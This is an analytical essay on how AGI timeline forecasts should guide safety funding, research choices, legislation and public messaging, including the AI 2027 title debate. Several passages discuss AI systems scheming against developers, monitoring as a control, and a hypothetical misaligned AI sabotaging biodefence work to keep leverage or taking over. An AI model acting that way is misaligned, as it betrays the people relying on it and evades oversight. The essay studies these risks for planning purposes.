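A forecaster who expects AGI in three years may still give some chance to a much later date, and that can distort a simple count of researcher-years. Suppose the chance is 90% for three years and 10% for thirty. Mentoring with a four-year lead time then produces an average of 1.3 researcher-years for each one it uses, and even outreach to school pupils produces 1.1. But all of that research happens in the 10% case where AGI takes thirty years.

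Now suppose that work does three times as much good if AGI arrives early. A year of direct research is then worth 2.8 units on average, while mentoring with a four-year lead time is still worth only 1.3. A programme with a one-year lead time is worth about 4.2, still more than research. If the early date is two years away instead of three, that programme and direct research are equally good.

Programmes can shorten their lead times further by choosing people who need less training. An experienced manager, lawyer or security engineer may need only a few months to learn about AI safety, whereas a first-year student also has to learn a profession. Bergal still wants more university groups and workshops for young people, because she has seen some of them start useful work within a year. When AGI is this close, funders should judge such groups by how many members start useful work before graduating.

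## Which research and policy work to back

When funders choose between projects, AGI's expected date matters most for slow work that adding people would barely speed up. Some kinds of research would take a thousand people almost as long as ten, and governments rarely agree on a treaty quickly, however many experts advise them.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

Working in parallel, fifty people can test fifty models for dishonesty in the time one person takes to test one. They can't divide up serial research this way because its steps must follow one another.

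Nate Soares of MIRI based an argument on this difference in *A note about differential technological development*. He imagined that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that 180 people could work on at the same time. The other 100 are for four problems that each take 25 years from start to finish.

On these numbers, thirty years is enough to finish all the work. In ten years, researchers could get 40% of the way through the four long problems, no matter how much money they had. In three years, they could not finish even the five-year pieces. A two-year delay would not change whether the work succeeds at any of these three dates, but it would give researchers enough time to succeed if AGI were 24 years away.

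Soares invented the numbers to explain his reasoning, and his evidence for long serial problems comes from the history of science. Mathematicians and physicists often build a field around slightly wrong concepts, and only a later generation, trained on those concepts, finds better ones. Einstein took about eight years to develop general relativity, and three steps of that length in a row would take 24 years. But these examples don't show whether alignment is a long serial problem. Someone who thinks companies can make AGI safe by testing and correcting it would count nearly all the work as parallel.

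Funding many serial projects at once can still help, because one of them may be based on the right idea. If each of thirty projects has an independent 3% chance of succeeding after ten years, there is about a 60% chance that at least one succeeds, but none will help if AGI arrives in year nine.

### What three kinds of research need

Researchers in basic theory study what it means for a mind to have goals, and how those goals might change as the mind becomes more capable. This is the most serial kind of safety research. If it deals with problems that many AGI designs share, as johnswentworth hoped, it may depend less than other kinds on how people end up building AGI.

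Methods and tests for current models become useful much sooner. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast that in late 2023 she asked researchers to propose harder tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Open Philanthropy made $25 million in grants as a result. One of the tests it funded, Cybench, measures hacking ability and is already part of many standard evaluations. But models quickly reach the top score on such tests, so researchers have to keep writing harder ones.

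People can also prepare for AI systems to do safety research. They can write project plans, measure which parts of the work AI already does well, and arrange access to the best models. This preparation is useful only if there is a period when AI is good enough to do the research and people can still control it.

| Kind of work | What it needs | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years |
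|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theory | Many successive steps, or AI that can take them faster | Clearer problems for AI systems to work on | Some intermediate results | Perhaps a full theory |
| Methods and tests for current models | AGI that resembles today's models | Direct use on the systems that matter | Useful if the design lasts | Mostly experience and trained people |
| Preparation for AI to do the research | A period when AI is capable and still under control | Plans that people use almost at once | Plans that need regular updating | Little that can't wait |

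These are rough judgments, and the one in the middle row depends more on AGI's design than on when it arrives. In an invented example, a project on current methods does 10 units of good if AGI resembles today's models and 1 unit if it doesn't, while a theory project does the same amount of good whatever the design.

| | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI resembles today's models | 90% | 60% | 20% |
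| Current methods, on average | 9.1 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Basic theory | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |

A funder who knows only when AGI will arrive should choose current methods if it is three or ten years away and theory if it is thirty. Learning the design could reverse the choice at ten or thirty years. If AGI takes thirty years but still resembles today's models, current methods do 10 units of good and theory does 8. If it takes ten years and looks quite different, theory does 3 units of good and current methods do 1. At three years, current methods are better with either design.

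A commenter on Soares's post thought the key quantity was the time between people understanding the basic shape of AGI and strong superintelligence arriving, and guessed that each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Extending it from two years to four would then be worth as much as extending it from ten to twenty, and adding a year to a two-year period would be worth about eight times as much as adding a year to a twenty-year one. If today's models already show what AGI will look like, the period has begun, and small delays near its end are unusually valuable.

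### Plans for AGI within three years

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he imagined a company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would follow any safety plan that delayed it by no more than three months. He wanted to have a good plan ready for such a company, and did not think anyone had published one.

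He assumed that the next two or three years would bring no breakthrough in alignment, no major treaty or legislation, and no basic change in how companies build AI. His median date for an AI that could replace a top researcher at an AI company was 2027. He thought people with later medians should still see at least a 10% chance of such an AI by then, and that this was enough to require a plan.

Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. The company must prevent anyone from stealing its best model. It must also be able to detect or stop scheming (secretly working against its developers) by the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research. The company could then use that AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in under a year, before building anything more capable.

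Because the deadline was short, he gave top priority to security, monitoring, better tests, research on scheming, and keeping models' written reasoning readable. He wanted fundamental research to continue at a lower priority, because he thought it was too risky to bet on solving the fundamentals first. He also suggested that researchers might do more good by writing 100 project proposals for AI systems to carry out later than by running experiments themselves, though he hadn't worked this idea out in detail.

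Some of the work he considered urgent would take years. He doubted that companies could adopt every recommendation for the strictest level of security within two or three years. Other protections might seem unnecessary until a company automated its research, and by then it would be too late to start developing them. A short timeline is therefore a reason to begin such work immediately, even though it may not be ready in time.

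Other plans from the same period also assume that deep understanding will probably come too late. In 2025 an Anthropic researcher proposed an approach called Bumpers, reasoning that a definitive solution to alignment could easily take many years and that companies would probably start using early AGI systems before then. The researcher thought people could still "muddle through" to a good outcome. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, from December 2024, was more concerned that companies had no public plan for which safety research to give their AI systems and had not committed any particular share of their computing power to it.

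In the comments on *What's the short timeline plan?*, one reader objected to Hobbhahn's claim that leaving out any of the urgent measures would very likely lead to catastrophe. The reader thought readable reasoning and good monitoring would probably be enough to stop the first research AI from scheming successfully. Hobbhahn agreed he had overstated it and said he meant that the risk would be higher than humanity should accept. The distinction matters to a funder with a limited budget, who could leave out a measure that is useful but not necessary.

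Another commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan relied on companies because he assumed that governments would not act in time. A plan that relied on governments would include demonstrations of dangerous abilities, briefings for senior officials, emergency preparations and detailed proposals that officials could use if they suddenly became interested. The commenter thought American policy was too hard to predict to rule out such a plan. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that President Trump has since signed an executive order that sets up voluntary evaluations and early government access to the most advanced models. The order falls far short of what Hobbhahn's plan would need from a government, but it supports the commenter's view.

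### Giving safety research to AI systems

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said that if people learned that AI had almost fully automated AI research, they might have only about twelve months before AI became powerful enough to take over the world. She proposed moving as much AI labour as possible from making AI more capable to protecting people from it, through work on alignment, computer security and defences against engineered diseases, and perhaps by helping governments negotiate.

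Cotra thought of this as a flexible version of a pause. By default, almost all AI labour would go into further AI development. A complete pause would reduce that share to zero, and a company or government could choose any level in between. She would much rather the transition took ten or twenty years than one, but she thought the same work would be useful either way.

The obvious objection is that this is circular, because people who don't know how to make an AI trustworthy can't trust its advice on how to do it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, thought this was mainly a problem for alignment research, and that AI could more easily help with other dangers.

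Cotra disagreed, because a misaligned AI would have reasons to sabotage other protective work too. For example, an AI that wanted to be able to threaten people with a biological weapon might design poor defences against one. The objection therefore applies to more of the plan. Her answer to the objection was that people will probably be unsure whether the AI is aligned, but can use several kinds of checks to decide when to rely on its work. Checking everything may make research too slow, but checking too little may give the AI a chance to take over. She was fairly optimistic that people could get useful work out of early systems not yet far beyond human ability.

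She also compared AI to cars, which help criminals escape but also help the police catch them. The comparison shows that people can use a dangerous technology defensively, but it doesn't answer the circularity objection, because an AI, unlike a car, could have goals that conflict with its user's.

How well the plan works may depend on the type of research. People can rerun an experiment, and a computer can check a formal proof, but it is much harder to check whether a new concept is the right way to think about goals. Cotra expects AI to be best at work with quick, clear feedback, which includes much of current safety research. The successes in mathematics described earlier suggest that AI could also solve theoretical problems once somebody has stated them precisely, but they are weaker evidence that it could find the concepts Soares thinks are missing.

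Adding more AI systems would not remove the need to do some steps in order. Cotra said that if 100 systems worked on a deep theoretical problem, one might find the first insight and the rest could then look for the next, but they would still have to find three or four insights in order. Faster thinking would help more than extra copies. An AI that thought ten times as fast as a person might finish one of Soares's 25-year problems in two and a half years, if the problem required only thinking.

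The same limit could slow AI development itself. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how limits on parallel work could slow or even prevent an explosion in research after automation. That would give safety researchers longer to use AI's help. But the limit may affect safety theory more than AI development, where researchers can try many methods at once and measure which works best. Epoch AI also points out that AI systems could improve at choosing research directions much faster than people do, which would weaken the limit for both kinds of research.

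Cotra thought the plan would most likely fail because companies would never redirect much AI labour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say that AI will help make future AI safe, but she knew of no commitments about how much AI labour they would use for this. In her example, a company has AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people and assigns only 100 of them to safety, less than a tenth of the roughly 1,100 people already in the field. If it assigned 10%, safety research would gain 10,000 person-years in a year. For research that can be done in parallel, persuading the company to raise the share from 0.1% to 10% would multiply the work done by 100, while extending the period from one year to two would only double it. For research that must be done in sequence, the extra year might help more than all the additional labour.

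The plan could also fail if the period lasted only weeks, or if AI became extremely good at improving AI before it could do anything else useful. Cotra recommends that organisations keep testing whether AI can do their work and start using it as soon as it can. Foundations may also need a quicker way to approve very large grants. At Open Philanthropy, a proposal usually started with a junior employee and passed through two to four layers of approval, which she thought would not work for a billion-dollar grant during such a period.

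This kind of preparation is most useful if AGI is close. If AGI is ten years away, a funder can do a little now and more later, when it is clearer what AI is good at. Writing a detailed plan now for AI systems thirty years away would probably waste money.

### Why some researchers keep long-term agendas

Soares anticipated part of Cotra's argument. In an imagined dialogue, a researcher who develops more capable AI tells him that once dangerous systems exist, talented people will rush to study them and there will be plenty of money. Soares replies that this would provide many more researcher-years but very few calendar years. If people have to rethink the basic concepts three times, he argues, five years will not be enough, however many people work on it.

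He also thought researchers should consider how success might happen. He expected that if things went well, people would have had more time than his median date allowed. This is the pessimist's reasoning from the section on leverage. But Soares did not want everyone to work on theory, and he was too pessimistic about it to recommend that humanity rely on it alone. MIRI has since made policy its priority, which fits his view that time is the main shortage.

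Theoretical research may also be worth backing when AGI is close. Suppose a theory requires four insights in order, and AI systems need four months to find each. In twelve months they would find only three. If people had already found the first, AI systems could finish the theory in that time. A little human progress now could therefore matter a great deal, even though it would achieve nothing by itself.

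This argument depends on AI producing insights at a moderate pace. One head start would not be enough if each insight took a year, and would be unnecessary if each took a week. The argument also depends on people picking the right first step, which early researchers often fail to do. Still, it is a reason to keep some theorists working, especially those who can write down problems clearly enough for others to take over. It is a weaker reason to fund ten new theory groups, since few newcomers would reach a useful result in three years.

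Soares objected to some work on current models because it also makes AI more capable. In his example, finishing all 900 years of parallel work would not be worth it if that brought AGI forward from 26 years away to 24. If AGI is only three years away, the four long problems are already out of reach, so someone who accepts his numbers has less to lose by doing such work. But bringing AGI forward would still leave less time to make policy and for that policy to take effect.

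### How soon a policy can take effect

A company can change its own rules within weeks if its leaders want to, and governments can sometimes force it to change them almost as fast. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 a White House group called the SI Force gave the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But a company can also drop a voluntary rule within weeks, for example when a competitor gets ahead.

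Laws take longer. Congress can write a bill quickly, but passing one is harder. For example, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, only seven weeks after publishing a discussion draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*). But by mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that committees approved that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

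Three serious bills on the most advanced AI were under discussion by December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, to be the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials both limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research.

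Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect eighteen months after passage, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Congress passed the Act in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, about six months after the median date Kokotajlo forecast in early 2026 for the arrival of an automated coder. Those measures would then be in force for about a year before AGI if AGI is three years away, and for about eight years if it is ten years away.

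The next table shows the chance that each measure takes effect before AGI, if AGI has the same chance of arriving every year. It assumes Congress passes the SAFE AI Act in six months. The lead times for the company rule and the treaty are guesses.

| Measure | Lead time | Median 3 years away | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company rule | 3 months | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency orders | 6 months | 89% | 97% | 99% |
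| SAFE AI Act, other measures | 2 years | 63% | 87% | 95% |
| The same measures, starting a year sooner | 1 year | 79% | 93% | 98% |
| International treaty | 5 years | 31% | 71% | 89% |

Persuading Congress to start the measures a year sooner gains a campaigner only about 3 percentage points if the median is thirty years away, but 16 points if it is three years away. A campaigner who expects AGI soon should therefore be willing to give up more for an early start date, and might accept a narrower bill if its emergency powers began immediately. One who expects AGI in thirty years can wait for a better bill.

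The table leaves out whether each measure will be adopted. So far only one of the SAFE AI Act's backers is a Republican. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, quotes co-sponsor Don Beyer as still asking experts for advice on the text. A donor could usefully pay for such advice now, while the sponsors can still change the start date just by editing a draft.

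### Staff to enforce the law

Bringing a law into force earlier does little good if nobody is ready to enforce it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this point about a proposal to require tests before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, would be responsible for the tests, and it would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every new advanced model before the requirement could have much force.

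That proposal expects private companies to assess the models, but no such industry exists yet. The institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test models directly, while the other two bills rely on independent organisations, so it may be the quickest of the three to put into practice. But the government would still have to hire people whom AI companies also want.

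California has gone further than Congress, passing a law on advanced AI, SB 53, in 2025. More than a year later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) was still discussing the choices the state faced in implementing it. The lead time for a law therefore includes the time needed to implement it after it passes.

A funder can shorten the rest by training evaluators and developing tests before any bill passes. Most of this work would be useful under any of the three bills and whenever AGI arrives, so it is a good choice for someone unsure which bill will pass or when AGI will come. It is more urgent if AGI is close, because staff hired after a law passes may not be ready in time. Cotra also wants governments to remove rules that make it hard for their staff to use AI, because otherwise regulators may fall far behind the companies they oversee.

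Transparency laws can also help show whether AGI is close. Cotra would like companies to report their best internal test results every three months, even when they have released nothing new. She also wants to know how many code changes AI both writes and reviews, since that shows how much authority companies have given it. Test scores alone would probably not alarm anyone, because models so often reach the top score on one test and are then given a harder one. The clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster than before, though that would come late.

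She would rather companies published this information than gave it only to a government agency. A small team of officials might not understand it quickly enough or persuade others to act, whereas outside experts could check it and change their minds in public. Companies have good reasons to object, since the figures could embarrass them in front of investors or help their competitors. But this kind of law could improve many later decisions by funders, researchers and governments, whether AGI is three years away or thirty.

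### Agreements between governments

An agreement between the US and China would probably have the longest lead time. The AI Futures Project's latest scenario depends on one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026), the US government realises in the late 2020s that it can't control the situation while companies and countries are racing, and the US and China set up a joint system to regulate AI.

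Recent diplomacy has not moved in that direction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that international meetings on AI have shifted from safety towards national sovereignty, investment and adoption. It does report growing agreement on one measure, that companies should publish safety frameworks and follow them, but a treaty to slow AI down would require much more than that.

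Cotra thinks it takes years for such an idea to become familiar enough that leaders consider it in a crisis. AI might quickly work out terms that suit both countries, but she expects people from each government would still have to meet, argue over the terms and agree to them. So even if AGI is close, some slow political work may be worth starting now, because it is the work AI will be least able to speed up later.

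Crises can shorten these delays. Hobbhahn's commenter gave the example of the Patriot Act, which the US passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Suppose that leaders become willing to negotiate on AI two years before AGI arrives. They might need one year if experts have prepared a draft agreement and a way to check compliance, but four years if nobody has. If the preparation takes three years, a funder would have to start it at least four years before AGI. It is already too late to start if AGI arrives in three years, but if it arrives in ten, the funder could start up to six years from now. Yudkowsky advised expecting only two years of warning, though, and a funder who does so can't safely wait those six years.

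If AGI is thirty years away, today's drafts will probably be out of date before anyone needs them. Funders would do better to pay for lasting contacts between scientists and officials in the two countries, who can write new drafts as the technology changes. Those contacts would also help if AGI is ten years away, though perhaps not if it is three.

### With two to five years left

If AGI is five years away, a funder might still see a new law take effect and a first group of trained evaluators start work before it arrives. If AGI is two years away, the funder would have to rely mainly on legal powers that take effect immediately and on people who already have the right jobs.

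Cotra's advice for this situation is to start now on whatever AI will be worst at when it becomes able to do most research. AI might design a protective mask in minutes, but factories would still need time to make billions of them, so she favours building stockpiles and other physical defences in advance. Long lead times make some of these projects more valuable when AGI is close, provided they can do some good before they are finished, and a funder who avoided every slow project would miss them. Half a stockpile of masks meets that condition because it can still protect many people, but an incomplete theory or an unsigned treaty may not.

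## The costs of planning for the wrong date and of publicising one

Most plans do worse if they assume the wrong date, though some work, such as stockpiling masks, is useful even if it is only half finished when AGI arrives. Someone who plans for AGI in thirty years will leave work unfinished if it arrives in ten. If they plan for ten years and it takes thirty, they may spend money too early, back research that soon goes out of date, and wear out the people doing it. Publicising a date also changes what other people do, and they may stop listening if the date passes without AGI.

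### Which mistake costs more

In the earlier examples, planning for too early a date loses more good than planning for too late a date. A funder who pays for testing tools because AGI seems ten years away loses 15 units of good if it takes thirty, since educating teenagers would have done 25 units instead of 10. A funder who makes the opposite mistake loses 8. In the research example, backing current methods loses 5.2 units if AGI takes thirty years, and backing theory loses 3.4 if it takes ten. The numbers are invented, but slow projects can do a great deal of good in thirty years, so passing them over loses a lot.

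Overwork follows the same pattern. Suppose a researcher does 1.5 years' worth of normal work each year, then burns out after four years and leaves the field. If AGI arrives in three years, they will have done 4.5 years of work rather than the 3 they would have done at a normal pace, but if it arrives in thirty, they will have done only 6 rather than 30.

There is still a reason to prepare early. A commenter told Karnofsky that the burden of proof reverses when people decide what to do, so those who want to wait should have to justify waiting. The commenter argued that what people do now because they expect AGI soon may still help if it comes later.

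Delay is also harder to undo because, as Delaney argued, people can switch from planning for short timelines to planning for long ones more easily than the reverse. But whether early preparation keeps its value depends on the kind of preparation.

*The practical value of flawed models* complains that a critic of early forecasts, who wanted plans that would hold up under "extreme uncertainty", mostly criticised the few people who reacted too strongly to AI progress, not the many who did almost nothing. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz argues that people can't postpone their decisions until there is a better model. Both are right that doing nothing is also a bet, usually on a late date, but some early actions are bad bets too, especially irreversible ones.

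### Money, degrees and other hard cases

A fund is a hard case for the commenter's argument, because nobody can spend the same money twice. Under the simple spending rule, a funder with a ten-year median spends 6.9% of the fund each year, and one with a thirty-year median spends 2.3%. The table shows the average cost of using the wrong rate, measured as the share of the fund that a funder using the right rate would have to lose at the start to do equally badly.

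| Mistake | Never corrected | Corrected after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for a ten-year median when thirty is right | 59% | 9% |
| Plans for a thirty-year median when ten is right | 35% | 12% |

For a funder who always spends k times the right share, the loss is 1 − e^(−L), where L = k − 1 − ln k. If the funder corrects the mistake later, L is multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives before the correction.

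A funder who never reconsiders its spending rate loses more by spending too fast, because little money remains if AGI comes very late. One who reconsiders after five years loses slightly more by spending too slowly, because AGI is more likely to have arrived by then. So the commenter's argument works only for funders who will slow their spending if AGI is late.

Leaving a degree can also sacrifice years' worth of work. Suppose a doctoral student has two years left, will do no useful research until they finish, and will then be 1.3 times as effective as they would be without the degree. If AGI is three years away, staying loses the equivalent of 1.7 years of work. If AGI is thirty years away, leaving loses 6.4 years. If the university allows a year's leave, the student can work for a year and then go back if AGI still looks distant. If AGI takes thirty years, this loses only 0.3 years of work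 compared with staying.

A failed public alarm is harder to reverse than either, since people may remember the date and forget the correction.

### The passenger in the expensive suit

Yudkowsky thought that announcing a late date could also do harm, if the people announcing it had enough authority. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he imagines a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who speaks up just as a few people are starting to listen to the call for the lifeboats. The passenger gives a 10% chance that the ship will sink within the week, and a 25% chance that sinking would cause real harm, such as many passengers having to swim to the next port.

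Yudkowsky believed that Open Philanthropy, without denying the danger from AI, had made people who were more alarmed look hysterical.

The analogy assumes that the passengers would otherwise have gone to the lifeboats. Shlegeris, if the reply is his, said that Open Philanthropy had used its reputation to encourage people to plan for AI in less than thirty years. Karnofsky wrote that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had felt like a big bet on early AGI compared with what most people implicitly believed. On this account, most people were not yet preparing for AGI, and Open Philanthropy was asking them to think about it.

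Both effects are possible, because a thirty-year median reassures someone who expected AGI in ten years and alarms someone who had never thought about it. Readers who already took AGI seriously also reacted differently from one another. Kokotajlo went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the inputs he disagreed with, and got a median of about 2030. He says the exercise changed his intuitions, not the other way round. According to the AI Futures Project's record of its past forecasts, his median was about 2050 early in 2020 and 2030 by November. Eli Lifland, later his co-author, had a median of 2060 in 2021, close to Karnofsky's published view, and thought then that people in AI safety were biased towards early dates.

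Yudkowsky said he probably would not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled Cotra's report as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on. Kokotajlo did build on it, though Yudkowsky doubted that this could produce anything sound. The label might have kept other readers from treating the report's estimate of 2052 as an expert verdict, but it would also have given people who ignored AI another reason to keep ignoring it.

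Keeping quiet also has drawbacks. The advisers who gave the confidential talk in 2018 feared that if they spoke openly about early dates, others would conclude that AI was worth getting into, not that it was dangerous. A commenter wished people like them would publish a hash of their beliefs, a code that hides a text but lets its author prove later what it said. This would help settle who was right but would not warn anyone.

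### Putting a year in the title

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence during 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's post about the reactions to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

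Yudkowsky thought the title sacrificed credibility "on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He argued that the authors would gain attention at first, and that more cooperative people would bear the consequences when 2027 came. He had long told people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". He did not complain before publication because he expected to be ignored.

Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had asked. In a survey of possible names, Kokotajlo had ranked *What 2027 Looks Like* first and *What Superintelligence Looks Like* third. In hindsight, he thought only the latter would have been better than the title they chose. Someone pointed out that its proposed web address also contained 2027.

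Others defended the title. One commenter doubted that any alternative would have drawn as much attention. Another argued that people who expect AGI soon should say so loudly, so that others can act in time and can see the mistake if it doesn't arrive. A third thought the year would hardly matter. If AI were advancing dramatically by the end of 2027, nobody would criticise the title, and if it were not, calling the scenario *AI 2029* would not have prevented criticism.

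The authors also denied having predicted AGI in 2027. They had chosen the mode, the year they thought most likely, and noted in a footnote on the front page that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and AGI has an 82% chance of not arriving in 2027.

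So the title was consistent with the authors' beliefs, but many readers were bound to take it for a forecast. Alexander hinted at the problem when he subtitled his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Even Lifland was imprecise about the distinction in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), where he said that the team had tried to show what it thought most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the front page to prevent misunderstandings.

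### The dates move later, then earlier

Over the nine months after publication, both main forecasters moved their medians for AGI later, as the AI Futures Project's record shows.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

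In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the quantities they could measure. By August, they and a colleague estimated the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and their forecast dates had begun to move earlier again.

The largest change came on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down. Such a researcher would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They also calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor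 of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

Newspapers had covered the earlier change badly. The Irish Examiner ran a Guardian report under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which made a changed estimate sound like a rescheduled event. The forecasters also complained that some newspapers had compared their old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, but measuring from the old mode of 2027 makes the change look a year longer.

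Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of such forecasts, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its AI policy on a fantasy and that AGI was never going to arrive in President Trump's second term. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having believed the scenario. But Marcus was wrong to treat a later median forecast as proof that AGI would not arrive early. By November 2026 the AI 2027 forecasters again thought 2027 likely, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in Defense One that superintelligence might come within a year.

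Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). People disagree about whether this helped. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that the thriller about a race with China drowned out the case for safety. Another reader considered it an immense success that a vice president had mentioned a pause at all, since officials had already been worrying about competition with China for more than a decade when the scenario appeared.

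### How much a missed date costs in trust

Krishnan's anger is an example of lost trust, but there is little evidence beyond such anecdotes that a missed AGI forecast makes people less willing to believe the next warning. In July 2026, six months after the headlines about the delay, Axios still gave advance coverage to the group's next proposal, to put off superintelligence until 2040. The coverage shows that journalists were still interested, but not that officials still trusted the group.

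There is also little evidence that attention to the scenario changed public opinion. Its authors had predicted that the public would come to see AI as a much more important issue, and in August they called this prediction their biggest error so far. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no change, although they thought people were paying more attention to AI.

Without better evidence, it is hard to say whether naming a year was wise. Suppose a warning that names a year does 10 units of good if AGI arrives by then, while one that gives a range of dates does 6 because fewer people notice it. If AGI comes later, naming the year does 5 units, because the missed date makes people ignore further warnings, and giving a range does 8. Naming the year is then better only if AGI has more than about a 43% chance of arriving by that year. If the missed date did less damage, so that naming the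 year still did 7 units of good, the threshold would fall to 20%. In April 2025 the authors' medians were all later than 2027, so they each gave AGI a less than 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which could be above or below either threshold.

Experiments could narrow this down. Researchers could show some people a warning that gives a single year and others one that gives a range of years, later tell both groups that AGI had not arrived, and then ask how seriously they took a new warning.

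People who lose faith in one group of forecasters may also turn to a less accurate one. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Someone who dismissed forecasts of early AGI in January 2026 and trusted superforecasters instead would have been less prepared for the rest of the year.

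One reader advised the *AI 2027* team to announce its later dates prominently, perhaps by renaming the scenario. Some people would say the team had backed down, but the reader expected ordinary people to trust it more in the long run. Frequent public corrections at least make it harder to accuse forecasters of hiding their mistakes.

### Dates and wellbeing

The evidence that talk of dates harms researchers is even thinner, and comes from two people who work on the subject full time. Yudkowsky thought such talk was bad for people's mental health, including his own. An *AI 2027* author wrote that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see timelines lengthen, which they had not done from 2020 to 2024.

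They also don't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the danger. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone might be just as anxious without a predicted year, or more so. A useful study would follow researchers through a large change in forecasts, such as the one in November 2026, and compare those who discuss dates often with those who avoid them. Until such a study exists, a manager has better reasons to limit overwork, which deprives the field of years of research if AGI is late, than to discourage talk about timelines.

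### If AGI is two to five years away

A funder who plans for a ten-year median when three years is right has less time to correct the mistake. Under the spending rule, waiting five years to review the plan leaves them as badly off as losing 29% of the fund at the start, because AGI has a 69% chance of arriving before the review. If they review the plan after one year, the loss is 10%. Planning for a three-year median when ten years is right costs 7% if corrected after one year.

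Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs AI to stay under control for longer than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback for a later date. A fund that would be empty by 2028 has no such fallback, and neither does a campaign whose whole message is that the end comes next year.

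AGI could still arrive after 2027 even if AI research goes as fast as the scenario's forecasters now expect. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence is about automating AI research. AI may need data from other kinds of work, which is harder to collect, before it can do everything human experts do.

The date could also pass without AGI because the warning worked. Since August, the authors have forecast when each milestone will arrive if AI advances as fast as is technically possible, and they are asking companies and governments to slow it down. If they succeed, 2027 will end without AGI, and many people will remember only that the forecast was wrong. Anyone who publicises an early date should therefore state the assumption that AI won't be slowed down as prominently as the year.
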